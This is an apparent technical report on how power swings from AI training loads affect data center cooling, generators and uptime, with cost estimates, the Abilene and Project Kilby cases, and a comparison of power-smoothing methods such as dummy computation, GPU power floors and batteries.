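Warmer cooling water reduces the need for chillers, but it leaves fewer degrees to spare when a pump stops. In *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026) found in a simulated case that warm-water cooling reduced power usage effectiveness from 1.43 to 1.25 compared with air cooling.

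### How the coolant evens out heat swings

How much the coolant evens out a heat swing depends on how long the swing lasts. If the water mixes well, the share of a regular heat swing that gets through is

1 ÷ √(1 + (2π*τ* ÷ *T*)²)

where *T* is the time between swings and *τ* is the time constant, roughly how long the flow takes to replace the water. If water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the 120 kW rack, the flow is 2.9 kg per second and replaces 50 kg in about 17 seconds. The table uses that figure for the rack and assumes a time constant of five minutes for the building's water loop.

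| Time between heat swings | Share leaving the rack | Share reaching the chiller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2% | 0.002% |
| 22 seconds | 20% | 0.2% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 30% |
| 1 hour | Nearly 100% | 89% |

Real pipes mix water less thoroughly, so more of the swing would reach the chiller. Even so, the rounds of a training job are unlikely to disturb the chiller, but a job that repeatedly fails and restarts several minutes later could. The water does not protect pumps and drives from voltage dips.

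### Hunting, short cycling and strained joints

A valve or pump "hunts" when its controller keeps overshooting the target and correcting. In the six-rack simulation, the controller adds 0.012 kg per second of flow for each degree above the target, plus a slower correction that builds over about 30 seconds. The researchers tuned it for stable operation at maximum load. At half the load and half the flow, the same adjustment changes the temperature twice as much, and the coolant takes twice as long to travel around the loop. Both make overshooting more likely, so a loop that passed its full-load test could hunt after a job stops.

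The simulation allows the temperature to vary by 2 °C. If the heat from the 120 kW rack drops by 80% for one second, the water leaving it cools by about 0.5 °C, which needs no response. A ten-second pause cools it by about 3.5 °C. If a job's heat dipped every 22 seconds and a valve closed and reopened each time, the valve would cycle 1.4 million times a year. The owner can compare that number with the actuator's rated life. A wider tolerance or a slower controller may prevent the wear.

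A long pause in computing can also leave a chiller with too little heat to run steadily. The chiller then shuts down, restarts when the job resumes, and may exceed the manufacturer's limit on starts per hour. The compressor's start counter shows whether this is happening.

Temperature changes strain joints because metal expands as it warms. A one-meter copper pipe grows by about 0.17 mm when it warms by 10 °C, but by less than 0.01 mm when it warms by half a degree. Shutdowns and restarts change pipe temperatures more than training rounds do, so they are a more plausible cause of leaks. The fastest temperature changes begin in the chip, as Mughees and colleagues describe. These changes can repeatedly warp the chip and squeeze out the paste between it and its cold plate. The chip then runs hot even though the coolant is at the right temperature.

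### Causes unrelated to power swings

Most of the ordinary causes of cooling trouble leave different traces from a voltage dip.

| Cause | First sign in the logs | Evidence on the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip | Several motors stop within a second, with undervoltage codes | Often none; motors run normally after a reset |
| Leak | Coolant level and pressure fall | Wet fittings, a split hose |
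| Dirty coolant | Pressure drop across a filter rises over days or weeks | Clogged filters or cold plates |
| Freezing | Flow falls in outdoor sections during cold weather | Split pipes or coils |
| Faulty controls | A valve or pump moves while heat and voltage are steady | A sensor that disagrees with a second thermometer |
| Poor commissioning | Trouble from the first weeks, often in several places | Trapped air, construction debris, a pump turning backward |

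Leaks can involve far more coolant than one rack holds. Haslam (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center*, reported that 5,000 to 6,000 gallons of propylene glycol had spilled from SpaceXAI's Southaven site and reached a drainage ditch. Six thousand gallons weighs about 23 tonnes, as much as 450 racks would hold at 50 kg each, so the fluid probably came from a tank or the building's main pipes. The cause is unknown, so the spill is not evidence for or against damage from power swings.

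Cold plates are especially vulnerable to dirt because their channels are narrow. If crews flush new pipes poorly, which is more likely when construction is rushed, the metal filings and sealant left behind can block coolant flow to one server while its neighbors stay cool.

Operators add glycol to water to lower its freezing point, but a common mixture with 25% propylene glycol still begins to freeze at around −10 °C. Hot weather also causes failures. Moon Traveller Herald's *Jellification* (2026), a journalist's blog post, reports that cooling failures during exceptional heat in Europe in 2022 forced Google and Oracle to shut down cloud services.

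### The Abilene outages

Axios repeated an earlier claim that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene went offline for days at a time. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* attributes the account of trouble with "power and cooling equipment" to The Information, a technology news outlet, and dates the trouble to the site's first winter of operation.

A second account comes from Bloomberg Government's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center*, published March 6, 2026. According to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms*, Bloomberg reported that winter weather disrupted parts of the liquid-cooling system and forced several of the campus's buildings offline for multiple days. "Several" may be an exaggeration, because Oracle, which runs the computers there, said on March 9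 that two buildings were fully operational.

The outage may have happened in late January. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Deep Freeze Shutters Some Energy-Consuming Industry Sites* (2026) reported on January 25 that a winter storm was disrupting plants on the Texas coast and had shut down almost 10% of US natural gas production. The timing is only an inference, because Abilene is far from the coast.

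Neither Oracle nor Crusoe, the site's developer, appears to have explained the outage publicly. In The Times of India's *After denying delay in data centre project with OpenAI for months*, Oracle says it is proud of its progress in bringing capacity online, and Crusoe says the companies are "operating in lockstep". Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect" in its March 9 post, and said the next day that the site was on schedule. The passages that Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* quotes are about construction and leasing, so they neither confirm nor deny the outage. The same article warns that a supposed insider's LinkedIn post about the site, shared as a screenshot, was fake.

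The mention of power equipment allows for other explanations. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* describes a site with both a grid connection and 360 MW of gas turbines, which Crusoe finished building in January. Possible causes therefore include a gas shortage, a fault in the new turbines, a disturbance on the grid and the computing load.

A power failure could also have caused the freezing. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) describes a closed loop with air-cooled chillers, which stand outdoors. While the pumps run, coolant carries heat from the chips to the outdoor pipes. If a voltage dip stops the pumps, the coolant in those pipes stops moving and can freeze. Repairs would then take days, even if the power returned within a minute.

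The public evidence best fits a cold-weather failure at a site in its first winter. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" approach "has definitely not been cheap", which also suggests commissioning problems. None of these accounts gives power swings as a cause. The campus has since grown, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimated its computing power at 824 MW as of November 1.

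### Logs that show which fault came first

An engineer investigating a cooling fault needs the site's power recordings, the fault codes from each drive, the coolant's flow, pressure and temperature, and the outdoor temperature.

If a power event caused the fault, the records should show this sequence:

1. The voltage at the drive's supply falls below its trip setting.
2. The drive logs an undervoltage fault within a fraction of a second.
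3. Coolant flow falls.
4. The coolant and chips warm up.
5. The chips slow down or the job stops, and the site's power drops.

When the cooling system fails first, flow or pressure falls while the voltage is still normal, and power drops last. With a leak, the coolant level usually starts falling before the flow does.

Infrequent readings can hide the order of events. In the 120 kW example, an alarm set 5 °C above normal would sound about nine seconds after the flow stopped, but a building-management system that saves one reading a minute could give the dip, the pump failure and the job failure the same timestamp. The engineer should therefore use the drives' own event logs and check how far each clock was wrong. Chip temperature records have limits too. Mughees and colleagues warn that throttling controls act on smoothed readings and can miss the briefest peaks.

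A controlled test can find a blocked cold plate or failed thermal paste that doesn't show up in the logs. *HeatCache* (2026), a study of liquid-cooled servers, holds a chip at idle, then at high power, then at low power, and records its temperature throughout. It uses the rise and fall in temperature to calculate how easily heat passes from the chip to the coolant and the outside air. An operator can run this test when a rack is new and repeat it later. If the chip now runs hotter at the same power, coolant flow and coolant temperature, something between the chip and the coolant has deteriorated.

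Power swings occur thousands of times a day at a training site, so one will have preceded almost every pump fault. To blame a swing for a fault, an investigator needs a recorded dip below the drive's trip setting immediately before the pump faulted. It also helps to check whether the pump ran through equally deep and long dips on other days. If it did, the investigator should find out what had changed in the drive or its settings.

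## Counting lost uptime and its cost

After one equipment failure, an operator can truthfully report uptime of 99.7% or 66% for the same month, depending on how it defines uptime. The failure also costs the landlord, the company renting out the chips and the lab using them very different amounts per minute.

### Five figures for one month

Suppose a fault shuts down a 100 MW site for two hours in a 720-hour month. One damaged generator then stays off, and the site runs at 80% of capacity for ten days. A training job also loses two hours reloading its last checkpoint and repeating the work done since then.

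| Measure | What counts as lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility uptime | Hours when the whole site is dark | 99.7% |
| Contract availability | Unplanned outages, with the ten days of repairs excluded as planned work | 99.6% |
| Capacity-weighted uptime | Every megawatt-hour the site couldn't supply | 93.1% |
| Useful training time | The same, plus reloading and repeated work | 92.8% |
| Time at full capacity | Every hour below 100 MW | 66.4% |

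The fourth row assumes the job can continue on 80% of the chips. If it needs all of them, its useful time also falls to about 66%.

Very short outages widen the gap between facility uptime and useful training time. If the power fails for one minute 50 times a year and each restart sets the job back two hours, facility uptime is still 99.99%, but the job loses 100 hours. Training sites also repeatedly stop and restart jobs because computer parts fail, according to the Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026).

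Over a 365-day year, 99.999% uptime allows 5.3 minutes of downtime and 99.9% allows 8.8 hours. Uptime of 80% means 73 days lost.

### What could 80% mean?

The claim that some sites have uptime near 80% comes from the unnamed financier in Malik's article, who added that investors in certain projects could feel the effects within 12 to 24 months if nothing improved. Malik doesn't name the sites, give the period covered or define uptime. The summary above 董's article nevertheless states the figure as fact.

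The financier may have counted any of these:

- **A late start.** If a site's power was due on January 1 but arrived on March 15, its first-year uptime is 80%, even if nothing broke.
- **Missing capacity.** One hall in five could be dark all year while the others run normally.
- **Planned shutdowns.** Donnellan and colleagues report that some large AI sites went up quickly with designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, which have little backup. Such a site may have to stop for routine maintenance.
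- **Idle chips.** The power may be available when the computers have no work, or when a failed network switch has stopped the job.

Total blackouts are the least likely explanation. A site would need about 18 four-day blackouts a year to lose 73 days, far more than anyone has reported, even at Abilene. Missing capacity or a late start seems more plausible. A lender can check by asking for the megawatt-hours the site delivered to its computers each hour and comparing them with the contracted amount.

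### Revenue per minute

Malik reports estimates that each minute of downtime costs a site somewhere between thousands and hundreds of thousands of dollars in revenue. The amount varies with the kind of site and its workload. 董's summary gives only the top of that range, but the article gives both ends.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so a site that earns $12 billion a year loses about $23,000 for each minute it is down. A site would have to earn about $53 billion a year to lose $100,000 a minute in revenue alone.

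The $12 billion is a realistic figure for one gigawatt of rented computing. SemiAnalysis gets about that much from a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, which it calls conservative. It also reports that large blocks of computing available soon are scarce enough to sell for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can each earn over $100 billion per gigawatt a year by selling access to their models on NVIDIA's GB300 systems.

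CoreWeave and IREN, which rent out AI chips, earn somewhat less than $12 billion a year per gigawatt. CoreWeave had revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Energy Mag. Its active power grew by nearly 500 MW during the quarter to 1.5 GW. If the average was 1.25 GW, CoreWeave earned about $8.3 billion per gigawatt at an annual rate, though some of the new capacity may not have been earning yet. Claw Times describes a $9.7 billion contract under which IREN supplies Microsoft with 200 MW for an average of five years. That is $1.94 billion a year, or $9.7 billion a year per gigawatt.

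A landlord who provides only the building and its power earns far less. Compute Law Blog puts typical rents for large tenants at $100 to $150 per kilowatt per month.

| Who loses the revenue | Yearly revenue per GW | Loss per minute, 1 GW site | Loss per minute, 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | $1.2–1.8 billion | $2,300–3,400 | $230–340 |
| CoreWeave, second quarter of 2026 | $8.3 billion | $16,000 | $1,600 |
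| IREN, Microsoft contract | $9.7 billion | $18,000 | $1,800 |
| Chip rental at $3 per GPU-hour | $12 billion | $23,000 | $2,300 |
| Scarce computing, highest price | $50 billion | $95,000 | $9,500 |
| AI lab selling access to its models | $100 billion | $190,000 | $19,000 |

Both ends of Malik's range are therefore possible, but for different businesses. "Hundreds of thousands" fits a gigawatt site only if a leading lab serves paying customers there and can't move them to another site. For a typical rented site of 100 MW, a few thousand dollars a minute is a better starting point.

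An outage at a lab's own training site delays a future model instead of directly reducing revenue. The cost of that delay depends on how soon the lab needs the model, but the rental price of the idle chips is a reasonable minimum estimate.

### Adding the other costs without counting them twice

At $12 billion per gigawatt, the 100 MW site in the first example earns about $137,000 an hour. Its outage and reduced capacity add up to 50 hours of full output, or $6.8 million of lost revenue. The owner should then adjust for several other items:

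- **Running costs saved.** Claw Times cites an estimate that IREN will keep about 85% of the contract's revenue after operating costs. At that margin, the outage would save at most about $1 million, mostly in electricity.
- **Repeated training work.** The two lost hours at 80% capacity are worth about $220,000. If the customer pays by the hour, this is the customer's loss, and the operator's revenue doesn't change.
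- **Contract credits.** Suppose the customer gets back 10% of the monthly fee if availability falls below 95%. This credit is worth $9.9 million. If it already covers the missing hours, the operator loses $9.9 million, and adding the $6.8 million would count those hours twice.
- **Repairs.** The owner should add the cost of parts, labor and any rented generators, then subtract whatever an insurer or manufacturer pays.

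Whether the operator owes a credit depends on how the contract defines availability. The customer gets $9.9 million if the contract counts the repair period as downtime, which makes availability 93.1%, but nothing if the contract excludes that period, which makes it 99.6%.

Many computing contracts are "take-or-pay", which Contrary Research explains as requiring the buyer to pay the contracted price however much computing it uses. This protects the seller when a customer has no work for the chips, but not necessarily when the site has no power. An investor would therefore need to read the clause on failed delivery before treating the revenue as safe.

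Customers' losses need the most care to count. Suppose a lab rents computing for $12 million and uses it to make $100 million in sales, and an outage prevents both the sales and the rent. The lab loses $88 million and the rental company loses $12 million, for a total of $100 million. Adding the lost sales to the lost rent would give $112 million, because it counts the rent twice.

In its annual survey, the Uptime Institute asks operators for the direct, opportunity and reputation costs of an outage. In 2025, 57% of respondents said their most recent major outage had cost more than $100,000, and one in five put it above $1 million. These figures come from only 94 answers, from operators of many kinds of data centers. A 1 GW site that rents out its GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour would lose $1 million of revenue in a 44-minute outage.

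Lawrence (2026) reports in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise* that prolonged outages in early 2024 cost Applied Digital more than $60 million in lost production at its cryptocurrency mining sites. The sites had no redundant power. The company now also provides data centers for AI.

### Spare machines and the wait for parts

A long partial loss can cost far more than a short blackout. At $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt a year, a 245 MW site that needs all seven of its 35 MW turbines loses about $670,000 in a two-hour blackout. If one turbine breaks and the site waits six months for a replacement, the missing 35 MW costs it $210 million. Six months may be optimistic, since Argus Media's *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) reports waits of up to seven or eight years for new gas turbines.

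Spare turbines reduce this loss sharply. The next table assumes that each turbine is available 95% of the time and that they fail independently.

| Turbines installed | Time with at least seven available | Average capacity lost | Revenue lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69.8% | 5% | $147 million |
| 8 | 94.3% | 0.9% | $27 million |
| 9 | 99.2% | 0.13% | $3.8 million |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.016% | $0.5 million |

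The first spare saves about $120 million a year, while the third saves about $3 million. The site would need six spares to have seven turbines available 99.999% of the time, as five would fall just short. A grid connection or diesel generators may be a cheaper way to cover the last few hours without enough working turbines.

Poor uptime may have a cause other than damage from power swings. In the first row, a plant with no spares and ordinary turbines can run at full power only 70% of the time, even if power swings do no damage.

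Lawrence argues that adding a spare unit to a site's main power plant is relatively cheap. Unlike a standby generator, the spare unit can earn money by selling power to the grid. Emergency backup for the largest sites often costs tens of millions of dollars to install and then sits mostly unused. The computers also cost so much more than the power plant that even one outage is expensive.

The weakest assumption in the table is that units fail independently. If seven identical turbines carry the same fluctuating load, they accumulate fatigue at a similar rate, and several could crack within weeks of one another. A spare that is rotated into service will wear in the same way. Spares therefore protect well against random breakdowns but much less well against failures caused by power swings. A spare that is switched off also takes minutes to start, so the site needs a battery to carry the load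 until then.

### The West Texas delay

The 2.67 GW campus that Malik mentions is Project Kilby, where Chevron and the developer Joulent plan to generate power for a Microsoft data center. Company documents confirm that the target date for first power moved. In November 2025, Chevron was targeting 2027 (Chevron, 2025). In June 2026, it announced a 20-year agreement with Microsoft and said it expected first power in 2028 (Chevron, 2026).

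The reason for the change is less certain. Joulent's chief executive attributed it to extra engineering for the 99.999% reliability that Microsoft required. Chevron's June announcement doesn't mention that requirement or explain the new date. Joulent's finance chief, Brian Boland, told Argus Media that buying turbines early had been critical to meeting "Microsoft's 2028 time frame", which suggests Microsoft may have wanted power in 2028 anyway.

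Chevron's investment decision also slipped. Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025) reported that Chevron expected to decide early in 2026, but by June the company expected to decide by the end of the year. Approving a power plant most of a year late will probably delay its completion, so the reliability work may be only part of the reason for the plant's delay.

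Raising uptime from 99.9% to 99.999% is hard to justify on its own if it delays the site by a year. If all 2.67 GW supplied rented computing at $12 billion per gigawatt per year, the site would earn $32 billion a year. It would lose $32 million of that at 99.9% uptime and about $320,000 at 99.999%. The delay would postpone up to a thousand times as much revenue as the improvement would save in a year. But at 80% uptime the site would lose $6.4 billion a year for as long as the problem lasted, and a year of engineering to prevent that could easily be worth it.

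These figures overstate the revenue at stake, because some of the power will run cooling equipment and Chevron plans to build the plant in phases. Microsoft could also use the chips elsewhere while it waits. Even so, the delay makes more sense if the engineers feared serious trouble at a plant with no grid connection than if they were only trying to remove the last few hours of downtime.

Boland described a design with several generating units and a battery that acts as a "synthetic reserve". The battery will absorb fluctuations in the data center's demand and support the system when a generator trips. The plant will start without a grid connection, though Joulent has secured the equipment to add one later.

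### Insurance

Malik interviewed insurers but quotes none of them. No public account shows how an insurer has settled a claim for damage from power swings, but the usual policy terms indicate where disputes are likely.

Machinery-breakdown insurance generally covers sudden, accidental damage and excludes wear and gradual deterioration. A claim for a battery that loses capacity over several months is therefore unlikely to succeed. A claim for a snapped crankshaft has a better chance, but fatigue is hard to classify because the crack grows gradually and the final break is sudden. Under some policies, the insurer would not pay for the cracked shaft but would pay for the generator it wrecked when it broke.

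Business-interruption insurance usually covers lost income only when damage covered by the policy caused the stoppage. If the insurer classifies the damage as wear, the owner may lose both the claim for the damage and the claim for lost income. In the seven-turbine example, the $210 million of lost revenue could matter much more than the turbine's price.

The owner should especially check the waiting period before payments begin, the maximum period they cover, and any exclusion for faulty design. A waiting period of several days would exclude most blackouts. A 12-month maximum could run out long before a new turbine arrives. The owner should also tell the insurer in writing if a generator approved for standby use now runs every day, and should ask the insurer before continuing to run a machine after an inspector finds a crack.

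Cloud customers can insure themselves against outages at their providers. Donnellan and colleagues found that 18% of organizations in a 2026 survey did so, a share that has risen gradually. This insurance protects the customers and doesn't pay for the provider's broken turbine.

### Why Uptime's outage rate can fall while new AI sites struggle

Donnellan and colleagues report that outages per site fell for a fifth consecutive year. In 2025, 50% of operators said they had had an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 53% in 2024 and 74% in 2020. This seems at first to contradict the view that equipment at AI sites is failing.

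The figures are of little use for judging large AI training sites, however. Donnellan and colleagues state that these sites are "not yet a focus" of their report because most have only recently opened and their designs vary so much, and that the frequency and causes of failures there aren't well understood. The annual survey also took place in the second quarter of 2025, so its three-year window began in 2022 and ended before many of today's largest AI campuses opened.

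AI sites would barely affect the result even if the survey included some. Suppose 10 of the 754 organizations that answered ran large AI sites and all 10 had outages, while half of the other 744 did. The overall share with outages would be 50.7% instead of 50%.

The survey also records whether each organization had an impactful outage, rather than the number of outages per site, so a company with one outage counts the same as a company with ten. This could hide a few sites that fail repeatedly. But if the typical operator now runs more sites than in 2020, the outage rate per site has fallen faster than the survey shows.

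Total failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) notes that the number of outages continues to rise while the rate per data center and per megawatt declines.

Uptime's separate count of publicly reported outages included 122 in 2025, but only those that noticeably affected end users. It could therefore miss a failure that stops a training job for a day, because the public may see no effect.

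Power problems caused 45% of the most recent impactful outages reported by Uptime's respondents, down from 54% a year earlier. In a separate Uptime survey, operators most often blamed UPS failures for power-related outages, followed by transfer switches and generators. Donnellan and colleagues believe that second-hand equipment and substitute parts from unproven suppliers contributed to several failures, which supports one of the competing explanations for cracked turbines.

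Network World's *Network outages, power failures strain data center resiliency* (2026) says Uptime did not go as far as attributing major outages to AI. It quotes Uptime analyst Daniel Bizo as saying that generators "would be highly stressed" during a switch to backup power if nothing smoothed the swings. Bizo was warning about what could happen, but three months later Malik attributed to Uptime the claim that batteries had already needed early replacement. That claim probably came from Uptime's work with individual operators, because the annual report doesn't measure how long batteries last. Uptime's outage surveys wouldn't count a worn battery replaced during planned maintenance, even at an AI site, because no outage occurs.

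## Choosing and testing ways to smooth the power

A 100 MW site that earns $12 billion per gigawatt a year loses $12 million a year for each percentage point of uptime lost, so expensive smoothing can be worthwhile if it prevents early failures. Smoothing methods either keep the chips drawing power during pauses or store energy and return it. They differ in speed, cost and which equipment they protect.

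### What operators have deployed since 2025

In June 2025, *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) listed the industry's first remedies: Tesla Megapacks, supercapacitors (which hold less energy than batteries but charge and discharge faster) and a dummy-load setting in PyTorch, a common training software package. In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues compared dummy computation, power controls built into GPUs, and rack batteries. They recommended GPU controls for the start and end of a job and rack batteries for the swings in between.

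Since then, large operators have adopted methods that need no new electrical equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of dummy computation on a region-scale training cluster at Meta. The region has 150 MW of power and 83,000 GB200 chips. Oracle uses a similar program in its cloud. NVIDIA has added capacitors to its racks' power supplies, and some sites, including Colossus, have large batteries. The evidence for other methods is less mature. It consists of a 10 kW laboratory prototype for multi-second smoothing in the rack and simulations of supercapacitor-backed devices at the grid connection.

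| Method | Location | Response and storage | Cost and waste | Equipment protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation | Software on each GPU | Milliseconds; stores nothing | Extra electricity; training up to 3–5% slower | Everything from the rack's power supply to the generators |
| GPU power floor and ramp limits | GPU hardware and firmware | Milliseconds; stores nothing | Extra electricity; limited service life | The same |
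| GB300 capacitors | Rack power shelf | Immediate; about 60 milliseconds | Part of the rack's price; little waste | Everything upstream, from very short swings only |
| Rack battery | In or beside the rack | Immediate; minutes | $0.35 per watt in prototype parts; battery wear | Everything upstream of the rack |
| Site battery | Main connection | Usually tens of milliseconds; minutes to hours | Land, inverters and batteries; battery wear | Generators and grid |
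| Flywheel with power electronics | Usually near the switchgear | Milliseconds; seconds | Constant friction losses | Everything upstream of it |
| Synchronous condenser | Main connection | Immediate; a fraction of a second | Constant friction losses | Voltage, and generators for a moment |
| Grid-forming device with supercapacitors | Main connection | Milliseconds; seconds to minutes | Price depends on the project | Generators and grid |

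### Dummy computation

Dummy computation fills each pause with calculations whose results nobody uses. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly, which reads each GPU's activity counters every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5% but used many CPU cores.

Meta's engineers considered starting the dummy work only when a pause began, but that would have required major changes to PyTorch, and their power meters were too slow to trigger it. Their program therefore runs constantly and times its own instructions. If these slow down because the training job needs the same part of the chip, the program stops using that part. Ardestani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3%.

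Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another way to detect a pause. A program repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny task and measures how long it takes. A long wait means the GPU is busy. The program reacts in about 5 milliseconds, though the published chart shows it working on a synthetic load.

Meta's chart shows the training pulses disappearing, but the dummy work draws only about 800 watts per GPU, and Meta allows each GPU up to 1,020. If all 83,000 GPUs dropped from 1,020 watts to 800 at once, power would still fall by about 18 MW. A site with a 10 MW limit on power swings should therefore ask how many megawatts of swing remain.

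The slowdown can cost more than the electricity. At $12 billion per gigawatt per year, a 3% slowdown at a 100 MW site costs $36 million a year.

Dummy computation can also fail along with the training job. Both Firefly and Oracle's program share each GPU with the training software through an NVIDIA feature called MPS, and Choukse and colleagues warn that a fault in one program can spread to the other. A crash could then stop both, leaving the generators to absorb the whole drop in power.

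### Power floors and ramp limits in the chip

NVIDIA's GB200 lets an operator set a minimum power for each GPU, maximum rates of rise and fall in watts per second, and a delay before power starts to fall after work stops. Suppose the power of a 50,000-GPU job would normally drop from 35 to 7 MW. To limit that drop to 2 MW per second, the operator would limit each GPU to 40 watts per second.

The power floor can be no higher than 90% of a GPU's rated power, while brief peaks can reach at least 110%. A 100 MW job can therefore still vary by 20 MW, as Choukse and colleagues acknowledge. In their simulation of a real training load, a 90% floor raised energy use by 10.5%. For a job that averages 90 MW, the extra energy would cost about $8 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

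The feature also wears out. The GB200 has a lifetime counter for it, and Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, call the expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle says the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use. Oracle made this claim while promoting its own software, but it also operates these racks at scale. A buyer should ask NVIDIA for the expected life at the floor and ramp settings the site will use.

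Burning energy to smooth the power suits rare events better than routine swings. Lowering a load by 32 MW at 2 MW per second burns about 71 kWh, which costs about $7. Filling a one-second, 32 MW dip every 22 seconds burns 35 MWh a day, which costs about $1.3 million a year. These costs support the combination Choukse and colleagues proposed, in which storage handles the frequent dips and the chips handle start-up and shutdown.

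### Capacitors in the power shelf

NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that capacitors take up about half the volume of the new power supply and store 65 joules per GPU, enough to cover a one-kilowatt drop for 65 milliseconds.

NVIDIA tested the new power supplies in one instrumented power shelf of a GB200 rack while the rack trained a language model. Peak demand from the grid fell by 30%. Jobs with longer pauses would benefit less, so the buyer should repeat the measurement with its own software. When a job stops suddenly, NVIDIA relies on a "burner" mode that keeps the GPU drawing power after the work ends.

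### Stanford's rack battery

EasyRider, the Stanford prototype, uses capacitors and inductors to smooth fast changes in power and a battery to smooth slower ones. When the rack's current drops, an analog circuit that doesn't depend on software raises the battery's charging current by the same amount, then gradually reduces it so the supply has time to adjust.

Jensen and colleagues tested it with an electronic load that replayed a training trace, and the power drawn from the supply never changed by more than 10% of the rated value per second. Their formulas show that, at that setting, the battery lets through about 1.6% of a 1 Hz swing but 33% of a swing that repeats every 22 seconds. Very little of the swing would therefore reach a shaft at its natural frequencies, but some of the slower swing could still reach a turbine's hot parts.

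The parts cost about $3,500 for 10 kW, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, parts for a 100 MW site would cost $35 million, roughly what a 3% training slowdown would cost in one year. The figure excludes installation, fire protection and maintenance, but mass production and a smaller battery could reduce it.

The researchers also found that EasyRider used 19% less energy than dummy computation, but they tested this on an old server with two GPUs. Much of the difference came from the dummy computation's warm-up of about 41 seconds, which would hardly matter in a job lasting weeks. The 10.5% from Choukse and colleagues is a better guide to the possible saving, though it comes from a simulation of one load at one floor setting.

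The prototype's main limitation is its size. Jensen and colleagues also show a 40 MW power trace with changes limited to 2 MW per second, but no 40 MW version of the prototype exists. Nobody has published a test of thousands of such units working together in a hot data hall.

### Where to put the storage

A smoothing device protects only the equipment between itself and the power source. Suppose a hall's load alternates between 8 and 40 MW. A battery at the main connection can hold the generators at a steady 24 MW, but the UPS, the building's transformers and the rack wiring still carry the full 32 MW swing. A battery in each rack would hold all of them near 24 MW.

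The UPS is the main worry. If its controls respond to the swings by charging and discharging its own battery, that battery can wear out early even while the turbines run smoothly. The wiring is less vulnerable. Heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the alternating load produces 44% more heat than a steady 24 MW, but only about half as much as the steady 40 MW that an engineer would size the wire for.

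Jensen and colleagues also object to site batteries because the owner must buy enough capacity for the full load at the start, and because the failure of one central system exposes the whole site. Choukse and colleagues point out that a central battery gains little from averaging across racks, because the power draw of the racks in a training job rises and falls together.

But a rack battery can't remove a swing that starts outside the rack. It wouldn't stop an unstable UPS from oscillating, as apparently happened on Dominion's network, or a chiller motor from drawing a surge, and it can't replace a generator that trips. An islanded training site may therefore need both smoothing in or near the racks and a battery at the main connection.

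Two sets of controls can also work against each other. For example, a GPU might burn energy to fill a dip in demand that the rack battery was ready to fill by charging. Mughees and colleagues find that the overlap between methods is greatest at timescales of seconds to minutes, where operators have to coordinate them. The designer should assign each device a range of timescales and test the devices together.

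Smoothing the power with a battery moves wear from the turbine to the battery. This is usually worthwhile as long as the owner budgets for replacement batteries, because crews can replace them one section at a time, whereas a new turbine may take years to arrive.

### Batteries and spinning machines at the main connection

A site battery's control method matters as much as its size. A grid-following inverter measures the voltage and frequency before it adjusts its output, so the generator takes the first part of any jump in load. A grid-forming inverter holds its own voltage steady, so a jump in load draws current from it at once.

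*Integrating Data Centers and Grid Technologies At Scale* (Baggu, 2026) describes a hardware demonstration of this at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory in Colorado. Researchers connected a 2.5 MVA generator to a 1 MW, 1 MWh battery and used a grid simulator to imitate a data center. In grid-forming mode, the battery absorbed the load's fluctuations. The slides give no measurements of torque or fatigue, so the demonstration supports the method but doesn't show how much longer a shaft would last.

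A synchronous condenser is a generator without an engine or turbine. It spins freely, supports the voltage and adds inertia, but it can release little of its stored energy because it must turn in step with the grid. A 100 MVA condenser with an inertia constant of 2 seconds stores 200 megajoules (MJ). A 1% fall in frequency releases only 4 MJ, enough to cover a 32 MW step for an eighth of a second.

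A flywheel connected through power electronics can change speed freely. If it slows to half speed, it releases three-quarters of its energy, or 150 of the same 200 MJ. Flywheels tolerate frequent cycling well. Jensen and colleagues suggest that pairing a battery with flywheels or supercapacitors might extend the battery's life, but they didn't test this.

### The 16 Hz simulation

An E-STATCOM is a grid-forming converter with supercapacitors that connects beside the load. Engineers at Hitachi Energy, which sells such equipment, tested one in simulation in *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (Bana, Zakkia and colleagues, September 2026). The simulated data center's load swung between 60% and 100% of its rating at 16 Hz, which matched a torsional mode of a nearby generator. The device removed most of the swing and substantially reduced the oscillating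 torque in the generator's shaft.

The researchers also tested a load that varied by about 40% at 7 Hz, fast enough to make lights flicker. The standard flicker score fell from about 2.6 to within the planning limit of 0.8.

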